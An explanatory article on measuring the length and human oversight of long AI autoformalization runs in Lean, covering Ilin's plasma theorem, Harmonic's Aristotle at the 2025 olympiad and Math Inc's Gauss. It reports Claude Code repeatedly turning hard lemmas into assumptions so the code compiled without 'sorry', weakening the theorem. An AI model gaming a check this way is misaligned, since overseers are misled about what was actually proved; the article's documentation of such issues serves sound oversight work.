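# Long autonomous AI formalization runs and the human oversight they received

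## What is a formalization run, and how are its length and its human input counted?

Formalization means rewriting a mathematical statement and its proof in a language that a computer can check step by step. For decades people did this slowly by hand. The Liquid Tensor Experiment, which checked one theorem of the mathematician Peter Scholze, took roughly eighteen months of community effort, according to *Prove2Me* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a shared platform for formalization. Autoformalization is formalization by an AI system. Since 2025, AI systems have moved from olympiad problems to whole research proofs, including that of Fermat's Last Theorem, and the resulting code can run to millions of lines, which nobody reads in full.

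A formalization run is a period in which an AI system works on one formalization target, with or without people stepping in. Announcements of these projects tend to lead with a length of time, but that time often covers something other than the run. A typical example is the project described in *An AI-Assisted Formalization of the Poincaré Conjecture* (Zhang, Delaval and colleagues, 2026). The conjecture concerns three-dimensional shapes, and Grigori Perelman proved it in 2002 and 2003. The team completed its main formalization phase in slightly more than two weeks, but it had begun preparing in May 2026, and had discarded its first approach and restarted in September. The project therefore took about two weeks if only the main phase is counted, or several months if preparation is included. Neither figure measures how long the AI agents worked without help.

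### How Lean checks a proof

Most of the projects use Lean, a programming language and proof assistant. A theorem in Lean is a piece of code, and a very small one looks like this:

```
theorem tiny : 1 + 1 = 2 := by rfl
```

The word `tiny` names the statement, which is between the colon and the `:=`. Everything after the `:=` is the proof. Here the proof is one instruction, `rfl`, short for reflexivity, which tries to show that the two sides are the same. Lean builds the whole numbers by starting at 0 and repeatedly taking the next number, so 2 is the number after the number after 0. Working out 1 + 1 from the definition of addition gives the same number. If the 2 is changed to a 3, the line produces an error message because the two sides are no longer equal.

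`rfl` is a tactic, a program that constructs a proof. The proof is a term, an expression in Lean's core language, and the statement it proves is the term's type, much as "whole number" is the type of 7. Lean's kernel checks a proof by checking that the term has the right type. *Type Checking in Lean 4* defines the kernel as a program with the minimum machinery needed to build expressions in Lean's logic and check them. Tactics can be large and full of bugs, but according to Lean's documentation, a bug in a tactic does not threaten the soundness of the system, because every term a tactic produces still has to pass the kernel. The same check applies to a proof written by a language model, however the model produced it.

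Mathlib is the community-maintained library of mathematics already formalized in Lean. A project that needs mathematics outside it has to formalize that first, which can be most of the work. Zhang and colleagues followed a 2007 monograph by John Morgan and Gang Tian, which uses a classical fact about smooth structures on three-dimensional spaces in an opening footnote. Their Lean version of that footnote, with its supporting theory, takes up about 650,000 lines.

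Lean also has a placeholder for a missing proof, called `sorry`:

```
theorem nonsense : 2 = 5 := by sorry
```

This compiles, with a warning. `sorry` relies on an axiom, a statement that Lean takes as given, and this one can prove anything. Any false axiom has the same effect. In an example from the Lean Language Reference's *Axioms*, one line declares a false statement true and the next derives 2 = 5 from it. Ordinary mathematics in Lean rests on three standard axioms, and the command `#print axioms` lists every axiom that a theorem uses, directly or through other theorems. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof*, Lean's editor puts blue check marks beside a proved theorem even when a lemma it depends on contains a `sorry`. A finished formalization has no `sorry` anywhere, and further tools are designed to catch proofs that tamper with Lean itself.

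The kernel cannot check whether a formal statement matches what the mathematician meant. For example, Lean accepts `2 - 3 = 0` because subtraction on the natural numbers (0, 1, 2, ...) stops at 0. Someone who forgets this can end up with a valid proof of the wrong theorem. This mismatch between a statement Lean accepts and the intended meaning is called misformalization.

*Semi-Autonomous Formalization of the Vlasov-Maxwell-Landau Equilibrium* (Ilin, 2026) describes how Vasily Ilin, a mathematician at the University of Washington, used AI tools to formalize a theorem about a charged plasma at rest. The theorem was meant to cover smooth functions, which can be differentiated any number of times. The code instead used a symbol that means "analytic" in Mathlib, a much narrower condition because an analytic function must agree with its own power series near every point. Neither Ilin nor the AI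 noticed in ten days of work. Sébastien Gouëzel, who helps to maintain Mathlib, found the mistake soon after the announcement, in the only line he had checked. It was easy to fix, but the kernel's check had not revealed it. Such mistakes are not rare. Chen and colleagues cite an audit that found only about 43% of proved statements faithful to their source.

### Blueprints and dependency graphs

A blueprint is a detailed informal plan that breaks a long proof into small statements and records which depend on which, so that people or machines can divide up the work. The dependency graph is the resulting network, in which each statement links to the statements its proof uses.

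Chen and colleagues use a theorem about hypercubes as their example, and it is short enough to follow. The *n*-dimensional hypercube has 2ⁿ corners, each joined by an edge to *n* others. Hao Huang proved in 2019 that any set of 2ⁿ⁻¹ + 1 corners, one more than half, contains a corner joined to at least √n others in the set. The proof goes like this:

- There is a table of the hypercube's edges, with some signs flipped, that forms a symmetric matrix with eigenvalues √n and −√n, each occurring 2ⁿ⁻¹ times.
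- Keep only the rows and columns for the chosen corners. By Cauchy's interlace theorem, the largest eigenvalue of the smaller matrix is at least the 2ⁿ⁻¹-th largest of the original, which is still √n.
- In any graph with a signed edge table of this sort, some corner has at least as many neighbours as the largest eigenvalue. So some corner has at least √n.

In the dependency graph, Huang's theorem depends on these three lemmas and a small fourth one that links the signed matrix to the hypercube's edges. One agent can prove the theorem first, assuming the lemmas, while other agents prove the lemmas without looking at the theorem. The theorem's proof is complete once all four lemmas are proved.

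Blueprints predate the AI runs. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* describes how volunteers worked through one for the ordinary prime number theorem, whereas Math Inc's system Gauss took on the strong version. Progress was slow while people worked on it for a few hours at weekends. At a workshop in June 2025, participants spent five eight-hour days on the remaining goals, and Alex Kontorovich, who had designed the blueprint, added the last step.

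### What an agent does during a run

A language model on its own only produces text. A harness is the software around it that gives it tools, memory, tasks and often other agents to work with. For formalization, the tools include a Lean compiler and some way to search Mathlib. *From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI and formal mathematics, describes the basic loop, in which the model proposes something, the proof assistant executes it, and the model uses the result or error message to make its next proposal.

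Suppose an agent has to prove a lemma that still ends in `sorry`. It searches Mathlib for something similar, writes a proof and compiles it. If the error is trivial, such as a misspelt name or a number of the wrong type, the next attempt may fix it. If the error shows that a step does not follow, the agent can try another route or split the goal. To split it, the agent states two smaller lemmas, leaves a `sorry` in each, and proves the original from them. The original now compiles, and the project is probably closer to completion even though it has two `sorry`s instead of one.

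This is why the number of `sorry`s is an awkward measure of progress. In Ilin's project it was 25 on 2 March 2026, fell to 7 the next day and reached zero on 7 March. On 8 March it rose by 35 because the work had moved from an abstract version of the theorem to the concrete physical one. It was back at zero late on 9 March.

Sometimes the goal is false. Ilin mainly used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which sent individual lemmas to Aristotle, Harmonic's automated prover. Of 220 submissions, Aristotle proved 111 and disproved 28. Another 66 came back with `sorry`s still in them, and 15 failed or never started. Ilin thought the disproofs were arguably more valuable than the proofs because they exposed bad statements before anything else relied on them.

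If the loop's aim is code that compiles without a `sorry`, an agent can achieve it by turning a hard lemma into an assumption of the main theorem. Claude Code did this repeatedly. By 4 March the plasma theorem had 42 hypotheses, most of which the agent should have proved. The code compiled, but the added assumptions made the theorem weaker. Ilin had to write into the agent's standing instructions that "The goal is not to end up with 0 sorry's!" The final version has 12 hypotheses.

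A run of several days is a series of short episodes that share a set of files, because no model can hold ten days of work in its working memory at once. Claude Code's working memory filled up at around 175,000 tokens (a token is a short chunk of text, often part of a word), and the software then compressed the contents and continued. This happened 164 times. The lasting record is on disk, in the Lean files, the logs and the lists of open problems. In the project that *Vertex Operator Algebras in Lean* (2026) documents, agents had to write down every dead end so that later agents could narrow their search.

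### Four measures of length

Statements about how long a system worked mix up four quantities: the calendar time from the start of the project to its end, the longest stretch in which the system kept working without new human input, the number of agents working in parallel, and the tokens or computing power they used.

Suppose three teams each announce that an AI system formalized a theorem "in three weeks". Team A starts one agent and leaves it alone for 21 days. Team B runs one agent for four hours at a time, twice a day, on fifteen working days. After each run, a mathematician reads the output, repairs a definition or two and starts the next run. Team C spends eighteen days on statements and a plan, then runs fifty agents for the last three.

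| | Team A | Team B | Team C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar time | 21 days | 21 days | 21 days |
| Longest stretch without human input | 504 hours | 4 hours | 72 hours |
| Agents in parallel | 1 | 1 | 50 |
| Total agent-hours | 504 | 120 | 3,600 |
| Output tokens, at 100,000 per agent-hour | 50 million | 12 million | 360 million |

Only Team A has evidence that its agents worked unattended for three weeks. Team B has evidence of four hours of unattended work. Team C's agents worked unattended for three days and used thirty times as many tokens as Team B's.

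Published figures are often closer to Team B's. *Numina-Lean-Agent* (2026) reports "less than two weeks of intermittent collaboration" for a formalization of more than 8,000 lines, on which a mathematician and a Lean expert worked with the agent. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) reports about 80 hours of agent runtime within a one-week project. The system therefore ran for less than half of the week's 168 hours, or even less if the project's three Claude Code accounts ran in parallel.

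The number of agents varies far more between runs than the number of days. Chen and colleagues compare one of their own projects, a textbook on bandit algorithms, with another group's formalization of a combinatorics textbook. Six agents produced 151,000 lines in 13 days for the bandit textbook, while 30,000 agents produced 130,000 lines in 7 days for the combinatorics textbook. Little can be concluded from this contrast because the books differ, the models were of different generations, and Chen and colleagues say they cannot separate the effect of better models from that of a better harness. The 30,000 is also the total number of agents that took part, and fewer may have been working at any one time.

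OpenAI reported the number of agents, the running time and the token count separately when it announced a claimed solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about fluid flow. According to Jiang and colleagues, on the order of 10,000 agents ran concurrently, the search for the argument took 88 hours and used about 130 billion output tokens, and the Lean work took another 17 hours. If all 10,000 agents were busy for the full 88 hours, their combined running time was about a century.

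A token count can mean input or output, even though tokens seem the most objective of the four measures. Ilin's project generated 11 million tokens of output but read 2.8 billion tokens of input, 254 times as many, because the agent kept rereading the code. Money is an even less reliable measure. Ilin paid $200 for a subscription, but he estimates that the same usage would have cost about $6,300 at the developer price.

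The longest stretch without human input bears most directly on autonomy, but it is the hardest figure to find. Ilin's otherwise very full table of statistics omits it, although someone could work it out from the time stamps on his published prompts. Measuring it also requires rules about what counts. Hours when the system sits idle overnight should not. If a person corrects one of fifty running agents, the project has had help even though the other forty-nine agents have not. It seems better, by default, to end the stretch at any message from a person to any agent, even one that only says "continue", since the sender has judged that the work is worth continuing.

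Someone may still have been watching during a stretch without input, ready to stop the run. Ilin estimates that he actively supervised the work for about 50 of the 240 hours in those ten days, and he spent much of that time watching Claude Code work.

### What people supply, and when

Who wrote the code is only a small part of how people and agents divided the work, though reports of these projects often point out that people wrote none. Ilin wrote no code. In the project behind *Ripple* (2026), a Lean library about computing with chemical reactions, people wrote essentially none of the about 768,000 lines by hand. Agents also wrote all the Lean in the vertex operator algebra project, but people chose the targets, definitions, conventions and what to release.

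Counting prompts does not measure human input much better. Ilin's table lists 229 human prompts, excluding bare commands and automatic continuations, while a chart in the same paper shows 836 interactive prompts. Claude Code took about 27,000 turns, which gives 119 turns per prompt by the first count and about 33 by the second. Prompts also differ greatly in how much they affect the result. Most of Ilin's were short directives or confirmations, but the ones that forbade extra hypotheses determined what the theorem would prove.

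*From Formulation to Articulation* (2026), a paper on AI-assisted research in information theory, argues that splitting the work into human and AI percentages is extremely hard and also unnecessary. A person's reformulation of a problem may make an AI-generated lemma possible, which then makes the rest of the person's proof possible, and there is no sensible way to divide up these contributions. Jiang and colleagues instead recommend an "intervention history", a record of who selected the problem, supplied definitions, chose between branches, corrected meanings, looked for earlier work, wrote the exposition and took responsibility for the final claim.

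A history of that kind is easier to compare across projects if it sorts each intervention by time and by kind. The time can be before a run, during it, between two runs or after the last one. The kinds that recur are choosing the target, writing definitions, supplying a plan, setting priorities, correcting statements, redesigning the harness and checking the result. Here is how the Poincaré project and Ilin's plasma project come out:

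| Kind of input | Poincaré conjecture | Plasma equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the target | Before: the team picks the conjecture and the monograph to follow | Before: Ilin poses the question |
| Writing definitions | Before and during: GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, writes the milestone statements in Lean; mathematicians help design and review them | During: Claude Code writes them; Ilin reads the key ones |
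| Supplying a plan | Before: mathematicians prepare a blueprint, and the team sets about 90 milestones. During: mathematicians supply missing arguments | Before: Gemini DeepThink, a Google model, writes the informal proof; Ilin checks it by hand |
| Setting priorities | During: engineers assign milestones and cut off unproductive attempts | During: Ilin rejects false paths |
| Correcting statements | During: mathematicians add a missing assumption about families of curves | During: Ilin insists on fewer hypotheses. After: the smoothness condition changes |
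| Redesigning the harness | Between runs: the team restarts with a new workflow | During: Ilin sets up an automatic work loop and extends it from four steps to eleven |
| Checking the result | During: mathematicians review milestones and the final theorem | After: Gouëzel finds the smoothness error |

The table shows who supplied each input and when, which a single figure for human effort would hide. In the plasma project, an AI system wrote the plan and Ilin verified it, which is a different and much quicker job. If a mathematician corrects a statement before a run, the system may still work unattended afterwards. The same correction during the run cuts the unattended stretch short, and after the run it means that the system's finished product was wrong.

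Human input between runs is the easiest to overlook, because each restart begins a new count of the run's length. In the first Poincaré workflow, agents were given broad tasks, such as formalizing a chapter, and people reviewed the code afterwards. By the time the team abandoned this workflow, it had produced roughly 500,000 lines of Lean and taught them much about what agents could and could not do. In the new workflow, each milestone had a Lean statement that agents could not change and that mathematicians reviewed before or alongside the proof work. Zhang and colleagues attribute the speed of the final phase largely to this reorganization and say that the earlier work remained valuable. An announcement that mentioned only the two weeks would have left out both the earlier work and the reorganization.

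The total of human hours can be low partly because people have not yet done the work that follows a run. As of 2 July 2026, the repository described in *EconCSLib* (2026) held 20 fully formalized economics and computation papers and 4 partial ones, in nearly a million lines of Lean. The code compiled, and an AI review had judged the statements faithful, but a person who can read Lean still had to confirm the translations.

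The scheme also helps clarify the word "autonomously". *Ripple* claims that several large parts of the library needed no human mathematical input, and that agents read the source papers and produced the formalizations autonomously, with people limited to "direction and review". Direction presumably covers choosing targets and priorities, and review covers checking and perhaps correcting. That leaves the agents with a substantial share of the work, including the definitions, the detailed plan and the proofs. The work took roughly four months, but that is the length of the whole project under human direction. The longest unattended stretch within it could be anything from an afternoon to several weeks.

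## What did Aristotle do alone on the 2025 olympiad problems, and what was prepared for it?

Aristotle is the prover that handled individual lemmas in Ilin's plasma project. On 28 July 2025 its maker, Harmonic, announced that Aristotle had solved five of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for school students. Five perfect solutions earned a human contestant a gold medal. Harmonic described the system that October in a technical report, *Aristotle* (Achim, Best, Der and colleagues, 2025).

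The 2025 olympiad problems are short, so it is fairly easy to see what people gave Aristotle and what it did with their input. The result has since been surpassed, as AI systems have gone on to formalize whole research proofs. It may have shown little about progress even at the time. In *We didn't learn much from the IMO*, Epoch AI argued that the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI systems could already solve.

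### From the exam paper to a Lean theorem

The olympiad problems are written in ordinary language, but Aristotle's prover needs a statement in Lean. According to Achim and colleagues, people at Harmonic translated each problem by hand, and this was the only formalization people did in the evaluation. Aristotle itself wrote the statements of the many lemmas in its proofs.

Problem 3 on the IMO (2025) exam paper is about functions *f* that turn positive integers into positive integers. Such a function is "bonza" if *f*(*a*) divides *b*ᵃ − *f*(*b*)^*f*(*a*) for all positive integers *a* and *b*. Contestants had to determine the smallest real number *c* such that *f*(*n*) ≤ *cn* for every bonza function and every *n*. Here is a simplified version of the translation in the public repository of Harmonic, without the conversions between types of number:

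```
def Bonza (f : ℕ+ → ℕ+) : Prop :=
  ∀ a b, b ^ a ≡ f b ^ f a [MOD f a]

theorem problem_3 :
  IsLeast {c | ∀ f, Bonza f → ∀ n, f n ≤ c * n} 4 := by
  sorry
```

The symbol `ℕ+` stands for the positive integers. The first two lines define "bonza" by requiring two numbers to leave the same remainder on division by *f*(*a*), rather than requiring *f*(*a*) to divide their difference. The two conditions are equivalent, but the remainder form avoids Lean's subtraction on natural numbers, which stops at 0. The last part is the claim that 4 is the least constant *c* that works.

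All five non-geometry problems at the 2025 olympiad asked contestants to find an answer, as Joseph Myers pointed out in *IMO 2025 problem statements* (Myers, Furman and colleagues, 2025), a discussion on the Lean community's forum. Myers's own Lean versions each contain two `sorry` placeholders, one for the answer and one for the proof. Harmonic's versions of the four non-geometry problems it solved already contain the answers, which the exam paper does not give. In *Harmonic* (Meiburg, Myers and Asher, 2025), a thread on the same forum, Myers asked whether the AI had therefore received the problems in "easy mode".

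Tudor Achim, Harmonic's chief executive, replied that a separate system had proposed the answers and that the prover had received only the final answer, without any reasoning. Achim and colleagues later described that system as a language model with basic mathematical programming tools. So an AI system found the 4, although the prover did not. The mathematician Emily Riehl then asked whether the separate system had written the whole Lean statement or only an answer for people to insert, and how long each stage had taken. Nobody answered her in the thread. The technical report states that people translated the problems, but not who put the answers into Lean. That hardly matters when the answer is the number 4, but the answer to Problem 4 is the set of all numbers of the form 6 · 12ᵃ · *m*, where *m* has no factor in common with 10, and writing that in Lean is a small formalization of its own.

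Knowing the answer probably helped less than "easy mode" suggests. A prover that knows the answer is 4 still has to find a function that reaches the bound and show that no function exceeds it. General-purpose language models also seemed to find the right answer to every problem except the sixth some of the time, as Andy Jiang, another forum member, noted in the discussion of Myers's statements.

The translation could also involve design work. Problem 5 is a game in which Alice and Bazza take turns choosing numbers under different limits, and a player who cannot make a legal choice loses. Harmonic's version defines a strategy as a rule that turns the numbers so far into the next one. A rule can produce an illegal number, and the first player whose rule does so loses. This seems to represent the game faithfully, but a person had to devise it before the prover could start.

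### How Aristotle looks for a proof

Aristotle has three parts: a search program that writes Lean proofs, an informal reasoning system that suggests lemmas, and a separate geometry solver.

The search starts from Lean code containing `sorry`s and tries to replace each one with a proof. A large language model proposes actions for the current goal, each a fragment of Lean code with one or more tactics. Lean runs them and returns the remaining goals. The same model also estimates how promising each goal is, and the search puts more effort into goals with high estimates.

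Suppose the goal is to show that a function whose only values are 1, 4 and 16 is bonza. One action splits the goal into three cases, according to the value of *f*(*a*). Any successful action is enough to prove a goal, but this one succeeds only if Aristotle proves all three cases. The search therefore picks the action that looks best and then starts with the case that looks hardest, because one unprovable case would make work on the other two useless. It also tries to disprove each goal, so that it can abandon false ones.

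For harder problems the informal reasoning system breaks the work into smaller pieces:

1. A language model writes an informal proof.
2. It reorganizes the proof into a sequence of lemmas, each with a very short proof.
3. It translates the statements of the lemmas into Lean.
4. Lean checks the code, and the model corrects any errors that Lean reports.

The search then attempts the lemmas and the main theorem. If the theorem remains unproved, the model gets back its list of lemmas, each marked proved or unproved. It keeps the proved ones and adds new ones, either to follow a different strategy or to break a sound strategy into smaller steps. Between rounds on hard problems, Harmonic also retrained the model on Aristotle's own search attempts.

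The informal proofs can be useful even when they are wrong. For Problem 4, Aristotle produced an argument that confused sequences that always decrease with sequences that decrease at some point. Achim and colleagues report that it fixed the error while formalizing the argument and kept the main idea.

Harmonic's geometry solver works outside Lean. Its engine, Yuclid, starts with the facts in a diagram and keeps deriving new ones from fixed rules and systems of equations. On a standard set of 30 problems, it solved 17 and ran out of facts to derive on the other 13, all in about 0.4 seconds on one processor core. The solver follows the approach of Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry, in which a language model suggests extra points to add to the diagram when the engine gets stuck.

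### The proof of Problem 3

The released file for Problem 3 has a line of ordinary mathematics above each lemma. The argument goes like this:

- The function with value 1 at odd numbers, 16 at multiples of 4, and 4 at the remaining even numbers is bonza. Since *f*(4) = 16, no constant below 4 can work.
- Let *S* be the set of primes *p* for which *f*(*p*) is greater than 1. If *p* is in *S*, then *f*(*b*) and *b* leave the same remainder on division by *p*, for every *b*. This follows from the definition of "bonza" with *a* = *p*, together with Fermat's little theorem.
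- If *S* is infinite, it contains a prime larger than *f*(*n*). If *f*(*n*) were larger than *n*, both would be smaller than that prime and would leave different remainders. So *f*(*n*) ≤ *n*.
- If *S* is empty, *f*(*n*) is always 1.
- If *S* is finite but not empty, multiply its primes together to get *M*. Suppose *M* is greater than 2. Then *M* − 1 has a prime factor *q*, which cannot be in *S* because it would have to divide both *M* and *M* − 1. So *f*(*q*) = 1, and *q* leaves remainder 1 on division by every prime in *S*, and therefore by *M*. That is impossible for a prime smaller than *M*. So *S* contains only 2.
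- In that last case *f*(*n*) is 1 for odd *n* and a power of 2 for even *n*. Taking *b* = 3 shows that *f*(*n*) divides 3ⁿ − 1. If 2ᵏ is the highest power of 2 that divides an even number *n*, then 2ᵏ⁺² is the highest that divides 3ⁿ − 1. So *f*(*n*) is at most 4 · 2ᵏ, which is at most 4*n*.

The set *S* does not appear in the exam question. Aristotle introduced it, and the whole proof depends on it.

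The comments in the file are less reliable than the code. Where the argument needs *f*(*q*) = 1, the comment cites a lemma that holds only when *S* contains nothing but 2. That is what the argument is meant to prove, so the comment would be circular as an informal proof, but the Lean code below it gets *f*(*q*) = 1 directly from the definition of *S*. Martin Dvořák reported in the *Harmonic* thread that the released files compiled on his computer, although the automatic check on GitHub had failed.

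### Did the proofs need human checking?

In its announcement, *Aristotle Achieves Gold Medal-Level Performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad*, Harmonic wrote that the proofs "critically did not require human checking since they were formally verified". The mathematician Kevin Buzzard has objected that someone must translate the questions. Someone must also compare the translation with the exam paper to rule out a misformalization. For Problem 3, that means reading a few lines instead of several hundred, and the Lean community's archive has a separate formalization with the same answer. Problem 5 takes longer because the reader has to check the definitions of a strategy, a legal move and a win.

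The claim has a second problem, which concerns the proofs themselves. At one point the proof of Problem 3 needs the fact that 2³ is the highest power of 2 that divides 8. It gets this from `native_decide`, a tactic that compiles a question into an ordinary program, runs the program and accepts its output. The kernel does not check the calculation. It relies on an extra axiom, `Lean.ofReduceBool`, which is not one of the three standard ones. Dvořák found this axiom in the proofs of Problems 3 and 4, and Alex Meiburg, a member of Harmonic's team, later counted the uses:

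| Problem | Answer in the Lean statement | Released proof | Uses of `native_decide` |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 1 or 3 | Lean | None reported |
| 2 | None needed | From the geometry solver, outside Lean | Does not apply |
| 3 | 4 | Lean | 1 |
| 4 | Numbers of the form 6 · 12ᵃ · *m* | Two Lean proofs | 4 in one, 11 in the other |
| 5 | Alice wins above 1/√2, Bazza below | Lean | None reported |
| 6 | Left blank | None | Does not apply |

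Kim Morrison, a Lean developer, checked the proofs' uses of `native_decide` by hand and thought they were correct. Myers argued that a proof that needs such a review is an informal solution, as is a geometry proof that relies on checking a diagram. Achim defended `native_decide` as a powerful tactic that rarely causes errors, and said that Harmonic could turn it off with little loss of performance.

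Harmonic wrote that Lean had verified every solution "down to foundational axioms", but by Myers's standard that holds only for Problems 1 and 5. Of the other three solutions that Harmonic counted as formal, two use an extra axiom and one comes from outside Lean. It is hard to doubt that 2³ is the highest power of 2 that divides 8, and nobody in the thread claimed that any of the proofs was wrong.

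### How long did it run?

Achim and colleagues write that the best performance required a model with more than 200 billion parameters, many copies of the lemma system running in parallel, and several rounds of feedback. The main text of Harmonic's report does not give the number of copies or rounds, the tokens used or the hours taken. The second day of the exam was 16 July, so the proofs of Problems 4 and 5 took at most the twelve days until the announcement, and could have taken only an afternoon. The olympiad result is therefore not evidence that Aristotle worked unattended for days.

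Other developers have published such figures. ByteDance Seed reported that its Seed Prover took three days each for Problems 3 and 4 of the same olympiad, and two seconds for the geometry problem. In *AxiomProver at Putnam 2025*, Axiom Math listed the time and tokens used on individual problems from a university-level contest that December. The first problem took 110 minutes and 7 million tokens.

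### Aristotle after the olympiad

Harmonic opened early access to Aristotle in September 2025. By Harmonic's October report, the system had proved several theorems that were not in Mathlib and found four false exercises in a Lean version of Terence Tao's textbook *Analysis I*.

In a later interview on The Cognitive Revolution, *Mathematical Superintelligence*, Achim said Aristotle had become quite different from the olympiad version. Harmonic had by then opened it to outside users, who chose their own problems. Harmonic's co-founder Vlad Tenev mentioned results on the Erdős problems, a large collection of questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, but did not say how long Aristotle had worked on them or what the users had supplied. The interviewer, Nathan Labenz, said some users ran Aristotle by itself and others combined it with other companies' models.

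Ilin's March 2026 project is much better documented, but Aristotle received only individual lemmas, so the project was not a long Aristotle run. Aristotle's successes show that it could handle many separate tasks of that size, but they are little evidence of how long it could work on a large one by itself.

Users no longer have to write the Lean statement either, because Aristotle now accepts a request in ordinary language and formalizes it first. Labenz asked it to prove that "all is love", and it replied that this was a philosophical statement beyond what Lean could prove. Tenev thought the first version would have built a formal theory of the claim and returned a correct proof. The kernel would have accepted that proof, and only a person reading the definitions could have judged whether they expressed the original claim.

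## How much of the strong prime number theorem project did Gauss do, and what did people do?

On 11 September 2025, Math Inc announced that its agent Gauss had formalized the strong prime number theorem in Lean. The company said the work took "three weeks of effort" and mentioned thousands of agents running at the same time. According to the README of the public repository, *The strong Prime Number Theorem*, the code has more than 25,000 lines and about 1,100 theorems and definitions.

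At the olympiad, people translated each problem into Lean and left the proof to Aristotle. The people at Math Inc stayed involved for longer, writing a detailed plan for Gauss to follow and revising it when the agents got stuck.

### What the theorem says

The prime number theorem describes how primes become less frequent as numbers get larger. Many proofs use a weighted count of the primes, written ψ(*x*), in which every power of a prime *p* up to *x* adds log *p*. Up to 10, the numbers 2, 4 and 8 each add log 2, the numbers 3 and 9 each add log 3, and 5 and 7 add log 5 and log 7, for a total of about 7.83.

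Alex Kontorovich and Terence Tao organized a volunteer project to formalize the theorem in Lean. Lecture slides by Kontorovich list three versions:

- Weak: ψ(*x*)/*x* approaches 1 as *x* grows.
- Medium: the gap between ψ(*x*) and *x* is at most a constant times *x* · exp(−*c*(log *x*)^(1/10)), for some positive number *c*.
- Strong: the same, with 1/2 in place of 1/10.

The volunteers finished the medium version of the theorem in July 2025, and Gauss formalized the strong one. For *x* = 10¹⁰⁰, with both constants set to 1 for illustration, the medium bound allows an error of about 18% of *x*, while the strong bound allows about one part in four million.

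Both exponents come from the Riemann zeta function ζ(*s*), which encodes the primes and takes complex numbers as inputs. The proof writes ψ(*x*) as an integral of ζ′/ζ times *x*ˢ/*s* along a vertical line in the complex plane. Moving the line to the left past *s* = 1 splits off the main term *x* and makes the remaining integral smaller. But ζ′/ζ grows without bound near any zero of ζ, so the line can only move through a region without zeros.

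Suppose that, up to height *T*, ζ has no zeros within *A*/(log *T*)ᵏ to the left of the line with real part 1. Moving the integral that far left shrinks it by a factor of about exp(−*A* log *x*/(log *T*)ᵏ). Leaving out everything above height *T* adds a relative error of roughly 1/*T*, which is exp(−log *T*). The best choice of *T* makes these two errors about equal. Then (log *T*)ᵏ⁺¹ is about log *x*, and the total error is about *x* · exp(−*c*(log *x*)^(1/(*k*+1))). The medium proof has *k* = 9, which gives the exponent 1/10, and the strong proof has *k* = 1, which gives 1/2.

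Most of the new work in the strong version is therefore in proving that a wider region has no zeros. One tool for this is the Borel–Carathéodory theorem. Suppose an analytic function is 0 at the centre of a disk of radius *R* and its real part is at most *M* throughout the disk. Then its absolute value is at most 2*rM*/(*R* − *r*) on the smaller disk of radius *r* with the same centre. This helps because the real part of log ζ is log |ζ|, and upper bounds on |ζ| are fairly easy to prove. After dividing out the nearby zeros, one can use such a bound to bound the logarithm, and then its derivative, ζ′/ζ.

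This theorem was missing from Mathlib. In a forum thread, Kontorovich (2024) called it a "rate-limiting step" for the strong version.

### Who wrote which part?

Auguste Poiroux answered questions about the project for Math Inc. on the Lean forum (*Math, Inc, and Gauss discussion*, 2025). Gauss generated four of the seven main files. These files are named for complex analysis, the logarithmic derivative (ζ′/ζ), the zeta function and the zero-free region, which is where the strong version needs new mathematics.

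The other three files came from the volunteer project. One of them, `PNT5_StrongPNT.lean`, appears from its name to hold the last step, which goes from the zero-free region to the theorem. Math Inc changed a few statements, in particular the exponent, and used Gauss to repair the proofs. Maksym Radziwill, who had contributed to the medium version, recognized "big chunks" of the volunteers' code there with minor changes. Reusing the code made sense because the last step works in much the same way for any *k*. In April 2024 Kontorovich had planned to make the medium proof modular so that a better zero-free region would give a better error term.

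The share of the generated code that was new is harder to determine. In *Merging with Morph*, Kontorovich (2025) first guessed that the volunteers lacked only Borel–Carathéodory and would need about 1,000 of Gauss's lines, out of 22,000 by his count. Alastair Irving, another volunteer, replied that they also lacked the expansion of the logarithmic derivative as a sum over zeros and its application to ζ. He put the share at about half. Both were quick estimates, but Irving's fits the list of files better.

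People wrote the blueprint, though Poiroux said at one point that a language model had generated some of its informal proofs. He later said that people had written the TeX files. Both statements can be true if people pasted in or edited the model's text. Adam Topaz, a mathematician on the forum, thought it "pretty generous" to call the blueprint high-level, since most of its lemmas were steps that an ordinary proof would leave implicit. Poiroux agreed that it was dense compared with those of other projects and described it as an interface for guiding Gauss. He added that the gaps between statements grew towards the end, as Gauss's performance improved.

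Someone who formalizes a textbook proof has to notice every step the author skipped and decide how to state it. Here people had already done much of that in ordinary mathematical language by writing such a detailed blueprint, and Gauss wrote the statements and proofs in Lean. That was still a lot of work, but less than formalizing the theorem from a textbook would have been.

### The repair cycle

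Poiroux's answers give a fairly clear picture of what happened when Gauss failed:

1. Gauss takes a statement from the blueprint, usually one near the bottom of the dependency graph, and tries to write and prove it in Lean.
2. If it cannot, it produces an analysis of the failure. The Lean statement may be a misformalization, the step may be too big, or the informal statement may be wrong.
3. A person revises the blueprint, by rewording or correcting a statement or by adding intermediate ones.
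4. Gauss tries again with the revised blueprint.

When asked for an example of a step that was too big, Poiroux named the lemma `I_is_antiderivative`, which ended up with its own section of the dependency graph. As its name suggests, the lemma is about an antiderivative, a function whose derivative is a given function.

The proof probably needs one to take logarithms. A nonzero complex number has infinitely many logarithms, which differ by multiples of 2π*i*, so "take the logarithm of *f*" doesn't specify which one to use. In January 2026 Irving found this gap in the volunteers' own blueprint for the strong theorem, parts of which came from Math Inc's. He wrote in the thread *Math-Inc Pulls* (Rossi, 2026) that the fix is to construct an antiderivative *g* of *f*′/*f* and then show that exp *g* = *f*.

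A textbook might deal with the existence of an antiderivative on a disk in one line by citing Cauchy's theorem. Written out, a standard argument looks like this:

- Define *I*(*z*) as the integral of *f* along a path from the centre of the disk to *z* that goes horizontally first and then vertically.
- Show that the path stays inside the disk and that *f* is integrable along it.
- Take a nearby point *z* + *h* and subtract *I*(*z*) from *I*(*z* + *h*). Most of the two paths form the sides of a thin rectangle. The integral of *f* around a rectangle is zero, so all that remains is the integral along a short path from *z* to *z* + *h*.
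- Since *f* is continuous, it is nearly constant on that short path, and the integral is close to *f*(*z*) · *h*.
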